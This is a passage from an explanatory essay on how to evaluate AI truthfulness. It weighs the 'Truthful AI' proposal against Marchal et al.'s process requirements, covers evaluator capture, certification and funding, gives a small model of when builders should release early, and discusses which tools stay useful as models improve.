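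Marchal and colleagues put more weight on how a system reaches its answers. They would require it to show competence in each field before wide release. This includes distinguishing established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and explaining why experts disagree. The system must also make falsifiable claims and behave as an honest and humble inquirer would. The public would help decide which failures are acceptable in fields such as medicine and law.

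Under this proposal, the answer about crabs would have to meet more requirements. A chatbot could fail for leaving out the best objection or for not saying which discovery would change its verdict, even though nobody knows the right one. But a capable system could meet all these requirements in writing and still lean towards one side. The two proposals work best together, with *Truthful AI*'s standard applied to claims that someone can check and the process requirements applied to the rest. All of Marchal's co-authors work at Google, whose own models would have to meet these requirements. They accept that developers alone shouldn't set the rules.

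Either design gives somebody power over what machines may tell millions of people. *Truthful AI* warns that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship and propaganda. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online session with the authors, a questioner asked whether politicians and company heads inspired by the paper might put more pressure on AI systems to believe falsehoods or lie about their beliefs. If a government could declare a view of rent control negligent, chatbots would stop expressing it whether or not it was true.

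Having several judges makes capture harder. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Truthful AI*, one participant suggested having evaluators from across the whole range of opinion. Another feared this would split the internet into several censorship regimes instead of one. If people can choose whether to use a standard, and whose to use, no one is compelled, but they can pick a judge they already agree with.

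Certifying the judges doesn't guarantee trust either. The International Fact-Checking Network assesses fact-checking organisations against a code of principles, and Meta required its American fact-checking partners to be certified by the network. Meta still ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the fact-checkers too politically biased, though he had commercial and political reasons to say so.

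A public record of an AI evaluator's mistakes would be better evidence of its reliability. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, regularly publishes comparisons of its forecasts with what happened. An AI evaluator could do the same by including claims whose truth will soon be known among those it judges, then publishing its error rate on them. Checking its verdicts on these claims would not require another evaluator, whose reliability would also need checking. For philosophy, the best available check is for rival evaluators to publish their reasons and criticise each other's.

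Funders can also influence evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Forethought would like organisations whose incentives favour the public to build the tools, but expects few of them to have enough money. As a compromise, it suggests that they specialise in evaluation, which costs much less than building and puts pressure on richer developers. These evaluators would still depend on donors or governments, so a mixture of funders matters more than non-profit status, which OpenAI also had when it began.

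### Should careful builders hurry?

Good tests and evaluators take time, but Forethought also wants people to start using some tools before they are very good, to become familiar with them and give builders feedback. Early use might make trust lock-in worse. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden reply that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and that it would be bad if the people most worried about lock-in left that advantage to others.

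Their reply works only if somebody else would otherwise get there before good tests exist. Let p be the chance of that. Suppose whichever tool comes first keeps people's trust, and let g be the chance that a careful builder's early tool deserves it. Let h be the same chance for a rival's tool, and k the chance that people would choose a deserving tool if the field stayed open until good tests arrived. The careful builder should hurry when

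g > p × h + (1 − p) × k

If g is 60%, h is 40% and k is 90%, hurrying is better only when p is above 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. For general chatbots, p is no longer in question, because companies filled that place years ago. No tool yet dominates the scoring of politicians, so a builder there might do better to wait for a good audit. If good tests are unlikely ever to arrive, people would choose little better later than now, so k would be lower. With k at 65%, hurrying is better once p exceeds 20%.

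Builders can also enter early in a way that is easier to undo. The project that became Community Notes began in 2021 with a small group of volunteers, whose notes at first appeared on a separate website. A reliability tracker could start with a group of journalists who check its verdicts. It could also publish its errors and let users take their data elsewhere. This approach gives up some of the advantage of being first, but it lets builders find mistakes while few people depend on the tool. Early leaders in AI do lose ground, so the benefit of being first and the harm from early mistakes are both smaller than they would be if the first tool kept everyone's trust.

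### What better models would make obsolete

Early work is wasted if general progress in AI would have produced the same result anyway. Finnveden therefore asks whether a project's value will last. One reason it might not is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that, in the long run, methods that use more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Another is that richer companies may do the same work better because they profit from it.

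Halawi's forecasting system would fail this test. It relied on GPT-4, and newer models forecast so much better that good prompts wouldn't make up the difference. Finnveden expected many short-term improvements to stop mattering within a couple of years, and in this case he was right. His favoured projects include having AI write forecasting questions and work out the answers, which becomes more useful as computing gets cheaper. But companies that sell forecasts also want this data, so the work may not need outside help for long.

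Expert judgements look like the kind of human knowledge that Sutton warned against building into AI systems. They may well lose their value as training material, but they should stay useful for longer as a test, because developers need something to measure stronger models against, at least until every model scores near the ceiling. Tests of whether a chatbot favours its own maker are likely to last longest, since no company profits much from finding out. Old text also keeps its value, because there will never be more writing from before 1913, and a cleaned and correctly dated collection can be used for every later generation of models.

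Durability is only one of the things that matter, and Finnveden treats it that way. A short-lived tool can give its builders skills, start a track record, or convince a government that better tools are coming. It can also help with decisions that must be made soon. For example, if a city will vote on its rent cap next spring, a forecasting tool that will be obsolete in two years is still worth having now.
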